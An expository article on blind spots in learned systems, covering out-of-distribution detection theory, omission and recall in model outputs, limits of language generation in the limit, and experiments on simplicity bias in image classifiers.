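# Blind spots in learned systems and the completeness of what they report

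## What a blind spot is and what makes an answer complete

A blind spot in a learned system is a class of relevant factors that the system systematically fails to register or report, without any sign of doubt. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, and the large language models behind chatbots. Both make errors such as a wrong label or an invented citation, but a system can have a blind spot even when everything in its output is correct. For example, a language model can describe some of a project's risks accurately and omit the one that later causes the project to fail.

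Two bodies of research are relevant. One, mostly about classifiers, covers inputs unlike those in the training data. The other, mostly about text and databases, covers whether an answer contains everything it should.

### What a system learned from and what it meets later

Developers train a system on a collection of examples. The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs in that collection. The objective is the quantity that training rewards or, more loosely, the task the developers gave the system. For a classifier, the objective is usually agreement between its labels and those people supplied. Training adjusts the system until it scores well on the objective across the training distribution, and it rewards only that score.

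In use, the system may receive an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that comes from a different source than the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates two cases. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category absent from the training data, as when someone uploads a selfie to an app that classifies food. In a covariate shift, the category is familiar but its form is not, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs.

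Most classifiers cannot respond sensibly to the selfie because they rely on the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the categories their builders defined. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, for which no other classes exist. The assumption is usually built into the arithmetic, because the classifier converts its scores for the labels into probabilities that add up to one. The probability for a picture of a horse is therefore split between "cat" and "dog", and one label can get most of it.

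Missing examples do not always matter. Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, call an example benign if it is missing from the training data by chance, and malignant if it is missing because the data collection systematically overlooked part of the population. Collecting more data in the same way fills the benign gaps but not the malignant ones. Their example is the US census, whose advisory committee reported difficulty reaching homeless people, undocumented immigrants and people who speak little English, among others. A model trained on data with a malignant gap can still do very well on its developers' tests if the test data came from the same collection and have the same gap.

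### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and a low score can warn of an error. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the term known unknowns for cases that a model gets wrong with low confidence. An operator can catch many of these errors by sending every low-confidence case to a person. Unknown unknowns are cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence, so this review misses them.

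Their illustration is a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. Suppose that all the dogs in its training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown. The pictures contain plenty of other useful evidence, such as nose shape and whiskers, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly. A classifier that relies only on colour therefore fully satisfies its objective, and nothing in training pushes it to use other features. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

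The white dog is an example of covariate shift because "dog" was already among the labels. A third option, "neither", would therefore not have fixed the error, and the picture contains nothing that a detector for new kinds of animal is designed to flag. The classifier makes the same error on every white dog, and Lakkaraju and colleagues' search method assumes that such errors cluster rather than occur at random. The method groups similar inputs that the model labelled with high confidence. Within a limited budget, it then asks an outside source for true labels, sampling more often from groups where it has found errors. It depends on the data recording some feature that marks the affected group. Without one, they point out, no method can do better than blind search.

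Chung and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" differently, for examples that occur in the test data but are missing from the training data, regardless of how the model handles them. They suggest that this use is more appropriate. The white dog fits both definitions, but a missing example that the model happens to label correctly fits only theirs. The definition based on confident error is more useful because a gap that causes no error is hardly a blind spot.

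### Precision, recall and a report on twenty risks

A classifier gives one label per picture, so its blind spots appear as wrong labels. A language model that writes a report can also leave out relevant information. PSNet's patient safety primer, *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, defines an error of commission as doing something wrong and an error of omission as failing to do the right thing. In text, a commission is something the output wrongly adds or alters, and an omission is something relevant that it leaves out.

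Three numbers measure these failures:

- Precision is the share of what the output reported that is correct.
- Recall is the share of what the output should have reported that it did report. It is the measure of completeness.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a project faces 20 real risks, and a report lists 8 of them and nothing false. Its precision is 8/8, or 1.0, and its recall is 8/20, or 0.4. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57. The ordinary average would be 0.7, but the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number. A second report lists 20 risks, of which 16 are real and 4 imaginary, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. A fact-checker would find four errors in the second report and none in the first, and might well recommend the first, even though it misses 12 real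 risks and the second misses only 4.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern in a small database entry on Marie Curie. The entry lists her citizenship as Polish and credits her with the Nobel Prize in Physics. Both statements are true, but the entry omits her Russian and French citizenships and her second Nobel Prize, in chemistry. The paper treats completeness as a yes-or-no property that holds only when recall equals 1.

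### Where a factor gets lost

A relevant factor can drop out at three points, and a different remedy goes with each.

The system may never have learned to represent the factor. The colour-based classifier, for example, has learned none of the differences between dogs and cats except colour. Rewording the request does not help, because the system has no representation of the factor to report. The remedy is different training data or a different objective.

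A system may also leave out a factor it can report because the task leads it to. For example, a lawyer might ask a language model to check a contract for tax problems when the contract also lets the other party cancel without notice. The model may check the tax correctly and never mention the cancellation clause, although it would explain the clause if the lawyer asked about it. A broader instruction may be enough to make the model mention it.

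Finally, the system may never retrieve or list the factor, even though the task calls for it and the system could recognise it. Razniewski and colleagues trace gaps in databases to several causes of this kind, including incomplete sources, inaccessible documents, and extraction programs that miss statements in the documents they process. Language models can also omit items when they have been given all the material. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Without reasoning first, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, reached an F1 of 0.93 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.67 when it had to write out all the words that fit the rule. With reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared (0.98 in both conditions). The gap remained when the task was to write tests for computer programs,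 where the prompt supplies no compact rule to apply item by item, and reasoning did not improve GPT-5.1's results on that task.

Asking the system directly about the missing factor helps to tell these cases apart. If the system then handles the factor correctly, the loss did not occur in learning. To separate the effect of the task from a failure of search, one can broaden the instruction without naming the factor and see whether the factor appears in the answer. But only someone who already knows what is missing can ask the direct question.

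### Why omissions are harder to audit

A person checking a report normally works from its sentences, and can look up a false one and strike it out. An omission leaves no text to point at, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put it in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written clinical notes. In the risk example, the checker finds that each of the eight listed risks is real, but would get the same result whether the project faced eight risks, twenty or two hundred. Chen and colleagues turn this into a formal limit that holds even for a reviewer who judges each item perfectly. In experiments, both people and models found omissions the hardest type of error to detect, which *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) attributes to their lacking the "concrete, locatable cue" that other errors provide.

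Ordinary review can therefore raise a report's precision but not its recall if the reviewer only deletes false items. After several rounds, the report may look much more trustworthy but still be as incomplete as the first draft.

Financial auditors faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, lists "existence or occurrence" (the recorded items are real) and "completeness" (everything that belongs in the accounts is there) as separate assertions. The evidence for each comes from different sources. In its guidance, the accountancy body ACCA criticizes auditors who only check the debts in a company's books against invoices, since that only confirms debts already on record. To find unrecorded debts, it directs auditors to start with payments and invoices dated after the accounts closed, and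 check whether the debts they reveal are in the books.

Outside evidence can show that something is missing without naming it. If a reliable text gives the number of physics laureates as 218 and a database lists 200, then 18 are missing, though someone still has to find their names. Razniewski and colleagues describe methods that use counts in this way.

Without outside evidence, a reader has to decide how to interpret what a report leaves out. In database theory, a statement missing from the database is treated as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. If a database has no record of whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" when asked if she was, and an open-world system answers "unknown". Someone who reads a list of eight risks and concludes that there are no others has made the closed-world assumption,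 probably without noticing.

### What the reference list contains

To count omissions, researchers need a reference list, an independent record of what a complete answer would contain. Interpreting any study of omissions therefore requires knowing what reference list the researchers used. In the risk example, the list contained 20 risks. If the researchers had known of only 10, including the 8 in the report, they would have computed a recall of 0.8 for the same document.

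Lists that look authoritative can be poor. Fox and colleagues considered judging AI-written notes against clinicians' notes of the same consultations. They audited 98 clinician notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of about 11 and 7 per note in the two collections, so they built their lists from the transcripts instead. As a check, they ran the same extraction on consultations they had scripted themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had written down. Lists that are certain to be complete tend to belong to rather artificial tasks. Chen and colleagues had a perfect list for one task because a computer can work out exactly which of 15 words contain a double letter. For another they used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and they warn that a model can lose marks for a genuine synonym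 that WordNet lacks.

An open question may have no definite list of facts that a complete answer must include. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can specify the full list. They assume instead that a chosen collection of texts holds all the key information, and score a response by the share of relevant facts from those texts that it covers. This makes the score computable, but leaving out a relevant fact doesn't lower the score if the texts lack it too.

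### Complete for which question

Completeness is relative to a question and a standard of relevance. A good summary leaves things out on purpose, so a complete answer need not list everything true. Razniewski and colleagues define a database as complete for a given query if it returns everything that an ideal database would return for that query. This definition works for a query about the member states of the United Nations, but not for one about Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but whether going for a walk or eating chocolate counts as a hobby is a matter of convention, and until someone settles the convention, there is no ideal list to compare with.

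Deciding which facts are important enough to include in a clinical note is difficult. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can leave out facts from the consultation, so they graded each fact by how much its loss would matter. Two AI models that graded the same details without guidance agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66. The pair of models and the set of facts also changed, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase, but the result suggests that graders need a written definition of importance to judge it consistently.

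Researchers who evaluate search and question-answering systems judge completeness by breaking the content of a good answer into short facts called nuggets. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), which automates a method from 2003, keeps the original distinction between "vital" nuggets, which a good response must contain, and "okay" nuggets, which are welcome but not required. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a public evaluation that scores responses by the share of vital nuggets they fully support.

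Whether a report counts as complete can depend on the standard used. Suppose that only 5 of the 20 risks are serious enough to affect the decision at hand. If all 5 are among the 8 in the report, its recall of vital items is 1.0, and leaving out the other 12 is reasonable. If none of the 5 is in the report, its recall of vital items is 0. Recall against the full list is 0.4 in both cases.

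## What can be proved about detecting the unfamiliar and covering everything

A developer worried about blind spots might want guarantees that the system will flag any input unlike its training data and that its output will cover everything it should. Theorists have studied both guarantees in settings simple enough to allow proofs. Neither holds in general, and theorists have spent much of their effort looking for assumptions that make one possible.

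### Why no detector catches every kind of novelty

An OOD detector computes a score from an input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that set off the alarm, and its power is the share of unfamiliar inputs that do. If a detector raised alarms at random, the two rates would be equal.

Any detector of unfamiliar inputs divides the possible inputs into those it rejects and those it accepts. If a new source produces only inputs that the detector accepts, the detector will never catch it. Someone who knew about the source could change the detector to reject those inputs, but unless the new detector rejected everything, another source could produce only inputs that it accepts.

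Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result that holds for every threshold at once. They start from a score that gives some different inputs the same value, as almost any single-number summary of a picture must. They construct a new source that produces each score as often as the familiar source does, but from a different mix of inputs. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the detector flags equal shares of inputs from the two sources, so it does no better than chance, even if the score is based on perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution.

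Suppose, for example, that the familiar source is a fair die and each throw's score is its probability under that die. Every face scores 1/6, so a loaded die that always lands on six produces the same scores. A detector that raised an alarm on every six would catch this die, but it would also raise a false alarm on one fair throw in six, and it would miss a die loaded to land on one. A hundred throws in a row would show that either die was loaded, but an OOD detector usually has to classify each input by itself.

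Zhang and colleagues conclude that every score gains power to detect some sources by losing power to detect others, and that developers have to specify which unfamiliar inputs matter. The theorem doesn't estimate how often a source that a score detects poorly occurs in practice, because the source in the proof is constructed for that particular score.

Their paper also explains how detectors can fail on less contrived sources. Some detectors use a generative model to estimate how probable each input is, and raise an alarm when the probability is low. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar inputs, and ten thousand unfamiliar ones that should have probability zero. If the model shifts 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar inputs, each becomes slightly more probable than any familiar one, so the detector ranks it as more normal. The usual measure of fit on familiar data,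 the average negative log-likelihood, rises only from about 13.82 to 13.83, so a developer who tested the model on familiar data would see almost nothing wrong.

### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can get close to the best detector. In the paper, a domain is a familiar distribution paired with an unfamiliar one. At test time, a share α of the inputs comes from the unfamiliar distribution, and the algorithm knows neither α nor that distribution. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if, as the number of training examples increases, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any classifier in its family can reach. The same rate of improvement must hold for every domain in the set.

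They derive a condition that learnability requires. For every domain and every α,

lowest combined error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

The left side is the best that a single classifier can do on the mixture. The right side allows one classifier for the familiar inputs and a different one for the unfamiliar inputs. The two sides are equal only if a single classifier can get arbitrarily close to the best result on both kinds of input at once.

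Suppose a model is trained on pictures of huskies and must later accept huskies and reject wolves, but the pictures are so blurred that the two look identical. Accepting every picture gives no errors on huskies and rejecting every picture gives no errors on wolves, so the right side of the equation is 0. But a single classifier has to treat identical pictures alike. If 30% of the later pictures show wolves, its lowest combined error is 0.3, which it reaches by accepting everything. If 70% show wolves, it should reject everything. The model can't learn which case applies from its training data, which contain only huskies.

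Because some domains overlap in this way, Fang and colleagues can prove that detection is not learnable over the set of all domains. The only exceptions are trivial families of classifiers, whose members all accept the same inputs.

Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that detection can be learned, even when no input can come from both sources. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite one is normally enough. The theorem covers families in which each input is rejected by at least one classifier and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier may accept.

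Detection becomes learnable under narrower conditions. For fully connected neural networks and sources that do not overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are so many possible pictures that a guarantee about what happens as training data grows without limit means little for a realistic training set. A more practical condition allows only a finite number of familiar distributions, which suits developers who work with a few fixed datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one classifier comes close to the lowest possible error both on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a single detection algorithm to work everywhere.

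### Letting the sample size depend on the distribution

This definition of learnability is demanding because the same number of training examples must suffice for every domain. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call this uniform learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They find that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the distribution.

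The simplest case assumes that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. The training examples are all familiar, so the detector never accepts an unfamiliar input. It does reject familiar inputs that lie farther than τ from every training example, but these become rarer as examples are added.

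Their proof of a "no free lunch" theorem shows why a fixed number of examples, N, is not enough. The proof uses 3N points that lie far apart, with a random 2N of them familiar and the other N unfamiliar. The training examples include at most N of the familiar points, and nothing distinguishes the remaining familiar points from the unfamiliar ones. A detector that accepts all the remaining points misses every unfamiliar input, for an error of α. A detector that rejects them all rejects at least half of the familiar inputs, for an error of at least (1 − α)/2. No method can guarantee an error below the smaller of these two numbers. If at most a third of the inputs are unfamiliar, the smaller number is α, and a detector can achieve that by accepting every input.

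For any one of these distributions, further sampling will eventually find nearly all the familiar points, and the ball method then works. But nobody can say beforehand how many examples that will take. Garov and Chaudhuri's results for several assumptions are as follows:

| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable with one sample size for all distributions? | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distribution? |
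|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a known distance apart | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum width for the familiar region | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum width for the familiar region | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | No | No |
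| As in the row above, and the familiar distribution has a density, so that no probability piles up on the region's edge | No | Yes |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable in this case if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector. In the counterexample, the perfect detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except the one that the unfamiliar source produces, and no finite sample of familiar numbers is enough to identify that number. If the familiar and unfamiliar sources are assumed only not to overlap, Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can guarantee an error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% from accepting everything.

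The positive results depend on information that familiar examples cannot supply. The ball method requires τ, which depends partly on the unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the required separation often appears in a suitably trained network's representation, the internal numbers it computes from an input. But the colour-based classifier of cats and dogs would represent a white dog almost the same way as a white cat. A detector that measured distances in that representation would share the classifier's blind spot and accept the dog.

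All of these theorems concern the worst case, meaning the sources on which a method does worst. Tests of real detectors don't use sources chosen to make them fail, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that an analysis of average cases might explain why practical detectors often work reasonably well. They also propose studying detectors that see a batch of inputs at once, which would help with the loaded die. None of the theorems gives an error rate for a particular detector on particular data. Measuring that rate takes experiments like those in the next section.

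### Generating valid strings without knowing the language

The theory of coverage concerns systems that produce text, and starts from a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit*. In this game, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, which may be infinitely long. It then reveals the strings one at a time, in any order, so that each string eventually appears. After each step, the algorithm must output a string from the hidden language that the adversary has not yet revealed. It gets no feedback on whether it was right. The algorithm succeeds, or "generates in the limit", if all its outputs are correct after some finite number of steps.

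Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 studied a harder version of this game, in which the algorithm has to name the hidden language. They showed that this is impossible for most interesting lists of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, in contrast, is possible for every list.

One of their examples shows that an algorithm can generate from a language it cannot identify. Suppose the candidate languages are sequences of whole numbers with a constant step, and the adversary reveals 3 and 7. The step must divide 4, so the hidden sequence contains 11, 15, 19 and so on, whichever one it is. The algorithm can list these numbers forever without making a mistake. But if the hidden sequence contains every positive whole number, the algorithm will produce at most a quarter of them.

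Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has a similar weakness. At each step it takes the candidate languages that contain every string revealed so far and selects a chain of them, each contained in the one before. The hidden language eventually enters this chain and stays there, but the algorithm never identifies which member it is, so it keeps moving down the chain. After some point it uses only subsets of the hidden language, so its outputs all belong to that language, but these subsets can become so sparse that the outputs make up a vanishing fraction of it. They left open whether another algorithm could avoid this.

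### Why consistency conflicts with breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the question a precise form. They replace the adversary with random sampling from the hidden language, and treat the language as the set of correct statements about the world. They look at everything that a generator could output after training on n examples, and define two properties:

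- A generator is consistent if the probability that it can output anything other than unseen strings of the language falls to 0 as n grows.
- It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen string of the language rises to 1 as n grows.

Consistency corresponds to perfect precision and breadth to perfect recall, except that both apply to all the outputs a generator could produce and not to the content of one answer. A model that can output only the true sentence "I am a language model" is consistent but has no breadth. If a model can output any string, it has breadth but is inconsistent, because those strings include every falsehood.

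Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no generator in a broad class can have both properties if Gold and Angluin's naming task is impossible for the list of candidates. The class consists of generators for which a computer can work out whether a given string is a possible output. It includes every system that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as current language models do.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in the version with an adversary. Suppose a generator had both properties. After enough examples, its possible outputs and the examples would together make up exactly the hidden language. One could then compare each candidate on the list with this set, checking the first thousand strings, then the first million, and so on. Each wrong candidate listed before the hidden language would eventually disagree with the set on some string, but the hidden language never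 would. The first candidate still in agreement would therefore eventually be the right one, which would solve the naming task that Gold and Angluin proved impossible. Kalavasis and colleagues need further work to extend the argument to random sampling.

Weakening the requirement slightly does not help much. Kalavasis and colleagues also considered generators that may miss a finite number of strings but never output a wrong one. This is impossible for the same lists of candidates, at least for generators that eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs. Charikar and Pabbaraju, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), also reached a negative result on full breadth in the original game.

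If the algorithm also receives negative examples, which are strings marked as not belonging to the language, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for any list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback on wrong outputs, which developers often use in the later stages of training, may reduce false statements without narrowing what a model can produce. However, the theorem applies only to the idealised setting and requires the negative examples to be correct.

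### How much of a language a generator can cover

Full breadth is a yes-or-no property, like completeness in the strict sense. Later papers study how much of the language a generator can cover. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026), for example, defines generation with chosen minimum levels of precision and recall.

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measure coverage by putting the strings of the hidden language in a fixed order and calculating what share of the first N the algorithm ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows. They construct an algorithm that generates in the limit and whose lower density is always above a fixed positive number, so an algorithm can achieve validity without its coverage falling to zero. In later work, they raised the guarantee to 1/2.

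No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, mainly because the adversary and the algorithm each produce one string per step and the algorithm gets no credit for strings that the adversary revealed first. Even an algorithm given the full language in advance could lose about half of the strings this way. If it could output C strings for each one the adversary revealed, the benchmark would be C/(C + 1), or 0.9 when C is nine.

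This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, partly because density counts every string the algorithm outputs over an infinite run. Kalavasis and colleagues consider what a generator can output at one stage of its training, which is closer to the situation of a trained and released model. Kleinberg and Wei have a less encouraging result about single stages, for algorithms that name a candidate language at each step and, after some finite time, name only subsets of the hidden language. Such an algorithm can name languages of density 1 infinitely often, but for some lists of candidates it must also keep returning to languages whose density gets ever closer to 0.

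A high density can also hide large gaps. Suppose that for every k we remove the numbers from 2^k to 2^k + k from the positive whole numbers, so that k = 10 removes 1,024 to 1,034. The remaining numbers have density 1, because each gap is tiny compared with the numbers that precede it, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore use a stricter measure called lower Banach density, which is high only if coverage is good in every sufficiently long stretch, wherever it begins. They are motivated by language models, which represent texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A stretch with almost no outputs, which they call a sparse hole, would then be a family of related texts from which the generator produces almost nothing, the closest counterpart in the theory to a blind spot.

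The guarantee of 1/2 fails by this measure. For some lists of candidates, every algorithm that generates in the limit can end up with sparse holes of any size. In the proof, the adversary tries to reveal a long run of neighbouring strings. The algorithm could break up the run by outputting strings further along, but those strings are wrong for some candidates that are still possible. If it always did this, it would make mistakes on one of the candidates forever, and so would not generate in the limit. At some point it must therefore avoid those strings, and the adversary then extends the run.

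The adversary has already revealed the strings in such a hole, and the algorithm is not allowed to repeat them. In the hole, the algorithm therefore adds almost nothing to its examples, which is not quite the same as being unable to write about a subject.

Whether holes are unavoidable depends on how the candidates relate to one another. Kleinberg and Wei measure this with Cantor–Bendixson rank, which captures how many layers of candidates remain hard to tell apart on finite evidence. If the rank is finite and the strings lie along a line, an algorithm can reach 1/2 in every long stretch. Their paper *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the best achievable value on a line can be any number from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list of candidates and the hidden language. A single algorithm achieves the best value for every candidate on the list.

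In two or more dimensions, there may be no single best algorithm. An algorithm that covers one candidate as well as possible may have to cover another less well, so its designer has to decide which candidates matter most. Developers of OOD detectors face a similar choice, since no detector is good against every unfamiliar source.

### From infinite languages to a single answer

The coverage theorems do not give an error rate for a particular model. Generation in the limit means that mistakes stop after a finite number of steps, but there is no general bound on that number, and the algorithm cannot detect when it has passed that point. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the probability of error can fall exponentially with the number of examples, but the constants in their formula depend on the unknown distribution. Kleinberg and Wei say that their algorithms are not meant as efficient procedures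 for finite samples.

A generator with breadth can also give incomplete answers. Suppose the hidden language consists of all accurate reports about the project with 20 risks. A report that lists only 8 of them is accurate, so it belongs to the language. A generator with perfect consistency and breadth could produce either this report or the full list, and neither property makes the full list more likely. Conversely, a generator might give the full list every time but lack breadth because it can't produce some other accurate report. Even a proof that a model had breadth would therefore leave the recall of its answers unknown. Researchers have to measure recall against a reference list, as in tests with planted omissions, or estimate what is missing with statistical methods such as Good–Turing estimation.

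## Experiments on image classifiers and the features their training never required

The theorems about detection allow for the worst possible source of unfamiliar inputs. Experiments on image classifiers show what happens in more ordinary cases. Researchers can build the training pictures, choose which features predict the label, and test which of those features a trained network uses. They have found that a network can fail to learn a feature that appears in every training picture because another feature already gives the right answers.

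### Why a useful feature can go unlearned

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower this loss, and an example's gradient determines how strongly it influences each step. With two labels, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score for the correct label minus the score for the wrong one. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − p), so an example pushes m upwards with a strength of 0.5 when p = 0.5, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99.

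In the earlier example of black dogs and lighter cats, colour is easy to learn and could soon raise p to 0.99 for most pictures. The weights that could respond to nose shape would then get about a fiftieth of the push they got at p = 0.5. The push never falls to exactly zero, but the weights for colour share it, so the weights for nose shape have little chance to catch up.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It analysed a simple case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, and showed that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the analysis to features of different strengths. Its main theorem states that if two features overlap slightly in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained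 network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two labels and a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. The theorem compares only the end results of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it does not directly show gradients shrinking during training.

A small experiment in *Gradient Starvation* shows that a slight change in the data can trigger the effect. The researchers trained a network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow straight gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding standard regularisation (methods meant to stop a network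 from fitting its examples too closely) did not make it use the vertical coordinate again.

### Networks that ignore half of each picture

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how extreme this preference can be. They made pictures with two halves, a handwritten digit and a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart almost perfectly, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four well-known types of network trained on the combined pictures reached 100%, but they relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicles with random ones had essentially no effect on the networks' scores, while replacing the digits reduced their predictions to chance.

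A network trained this way would presumably label a 0 combined with a truck as confidently as a 0 combined with a car. Shah and colleagues warn that methods that use a network's output scores to detect unfamiliar inputs may fail, because the scores do not change when the ignored half of the image does.

Networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 more complex ones used only the simple feature, although any one of the features was enough to predict the label. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned to use the others and reached 100% accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time and each complex feature could predict it every time, but the networks still relied on the simple one and got about 5% of test cases wrong. Combining several independently trained networks didn't solve the problem,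 because they all failed to use the same complex features.

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and gradient starvation may be only part of the explanation. Shah and colleagues proved that the bias occurs in a small network trained with a different loss, the hinge loss, whose gradient drops to zero once an example is correct by a set margin. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rival view that the bias comes from the network's design. On this view, the activation functions that transform signals between layers make even networks with random weights favour simple functions. If so, changing the loss would not remove the bias completely.

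The result isn't inevitable even for the two-part pictures, which are an unusually clean case. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task with a method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds networks that do use the vehicles.

*Gradient Starvation* reports a less extreme case, in which a network had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures (1,387 out of about 162,000), so a person's sex was a useful clue to hair colour. With ordinary training, the network was right 94.6% of the time on average. A developer who looked only at that average would have missed that it was right just 40.4% of the time for blond men, the group on which it did worst.

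The researchers then added a penalty on large output scores, which holds back the dominant feature and leaves more gradient for the others. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. They had to tune four settings to get this result. Another method reached 87.8% on the worst group, but a developer must already have found the blind spot to use it, because it requires specifying which misleading clue to correct for.

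The paper also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could predict all the moves in the book either by learning chess or by following the arrows, and it will typically follow the arrows. The book still contains everything needed to learn chess, but once the network follows the arrows, almost no training error remains to change what it has learned. Following the arrows would work perfectly well if every future position had one. Relying on the strongest features can also be an advantage because it keeps a network from fitting accidental patterns.

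### When more data helps

Collecting more data seems an obvious remedy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when it should work. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, and assign each candidate model a cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × average extra bits per example,

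where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the model's predictions are than the best possible ones. Suppose a model based on a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per example, and a model based on the shape of the object takes 5,000 bits and costs 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to N = 10,000, where the totals are equal, and the shape model is cheaper after that.

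Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with a colour and a small watermark. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue to the label. The watermarks were good clues, but a network could use them only by memorising many arbitrary patterns. As the theory predicts, networks moved from simple features to more complex ones as the training set grew. But more data can make a network less reliable, because with enough examples it becomes worthwhile to learn the watermarks, which may be useless on images from a new source.

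The formula also implies that more data does not help if the shortcut is perfect. In the case of the black dogs, a model that relies on colour needs no extra bits per example, so a more complex model would not need fewer bits in total, however many similar pictures were added. This is a malignant gap in the sense used earlier, and only pictures that break the pattern would fill it.

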